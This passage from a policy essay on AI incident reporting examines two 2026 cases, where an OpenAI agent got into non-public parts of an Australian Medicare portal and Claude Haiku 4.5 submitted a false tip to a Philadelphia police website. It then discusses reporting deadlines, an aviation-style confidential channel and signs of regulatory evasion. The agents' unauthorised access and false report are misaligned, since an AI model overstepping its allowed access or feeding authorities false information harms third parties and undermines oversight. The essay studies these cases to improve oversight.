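Someone also has to investigate incidents. Outside researchers examined the Hugging Face hack with OpenAI's permission, but they covered only 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. A regulator with legal powers could have asked about May, before that period began. According to Ziosi and colleagues, how to sort incident reports is one of the early decisions that will affect how California manages AI risk for years.

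### Two late reports

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health costs got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics portal. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that it saw patients' records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The government says the agent also wrote files to a server, but investigators had not confirmed this in September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the timeline.

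| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the breach | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public government inbox | 84 |
| 11 September | Officials read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's cyber-intelligence service | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

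Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). But about 58 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. If a rule like California's had applied, a deadline of 15 days from discovery would have brought the email forward by only about 11 days. A duty to monitor agents while they have internet access would have addressed the longer delay before discovery.

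OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A two-stage deadline would remove that reason for waiting. The government lost another 12 days after the email arrived, so it also needs a staffed reporting channel that alerts its cyber experts immediately.

The second case occurred in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). The police system marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

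The tip would not count as a critical safety incident under California's law, because it injured nobody and did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. A convincing tip could still have sent detectives after an innocent person. A reporting rule that covered only the largest models might miss the case too. A brief report would be enough, since the immediate damage was small, and officials could use it to look for similar behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic found other unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

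### Fear of blame and the aviation model

Companies may also stay silent because reporting an incident can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information can face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, and within about five weeks it had received the attorneys general's letter and Alabama's subpoena. Those inquiries were reasonable, but other developers will have noticed that they followed disclosure.

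Suppose reporting a near miss would cost a developer $10 million in lawsuits and lost sales. If the developer stays silent, it has a 20 per cent chance of being exposed and losing $30 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore $6 million, which is less than the cost of reporting. If a confidential channel cuts the cost of reporting to $2 million, the developer has a financial reason to report.

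Aviation has used such a channel since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports of mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives fines and licence suspensions for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days. That protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

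An AI incident reporting program could offer the same protection as the aviation system for prompt reports of near misses, while keeping full penalties for concealment and serious harm. Anonymity would be harder to preserve because a report about a very large unreleased model could come from only a few companies, whereas thousands of pilots might make the same mistake. The law would therefore need to limit how prosecutors can use a report, even if they can guess who sent it. The program should also accept reports from individual employees, as the aviation system does.

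Keeping incident reports confidential limits what can be learned by outside experts, who learned a great deal from the public details of the Hugging Face hack. A regulator could keep the first report private and publish an anonymous summary after the developer has fixed the problem.

### Signs that firms are evading a rule

Regulators can look for the following signs, each of which may have an innocent explanation.

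| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Data the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Several models sit just below a compute threshold | Chance, or similar budgets | Training plans and data-centre records from before and after the law |
| A model performs far better than its reported compute suggests | A more efficient training method | Records of teacher models, synthetic data and reinforcement learning |
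| A model scores lower on official tests than on outside ones | Different tools or settings | The model version and settings in each test |
| A company starts calling its software "advisory" when a law takes effect | Managers really do make the decisions | How often managers overrule the software |
| Outsiders keep discovering incidents first | Poor monitoring | The dates of each incident, its discovery and the report |
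| A developer reports almost no incidents | Safer models | Hours of use and internal activity logs |

A low number of incident reports is especially easy to misread. In August the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Without knowing how much companies use their models, officials cannot tell a safe developer from a silent one. They could compare

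incident rate = reported incidents ÷ hours of agent use.

Suppose one developer reports 12 incidents in 3 million hours, or four per million. At that rate, a second developer with 5 million hours of similar use would have 20 incidents. If it reports only one, chance almost certainly doesn't explain the gap, and officials should ask to see its logs. If the second developer had only 500,000 hours of use, the expected number would be two, and it would have one or none about 40 per cent of the time by chance. A reporting law should therefore require developers to submit their hours of agent use regularly, including for periods with no incidents to report.
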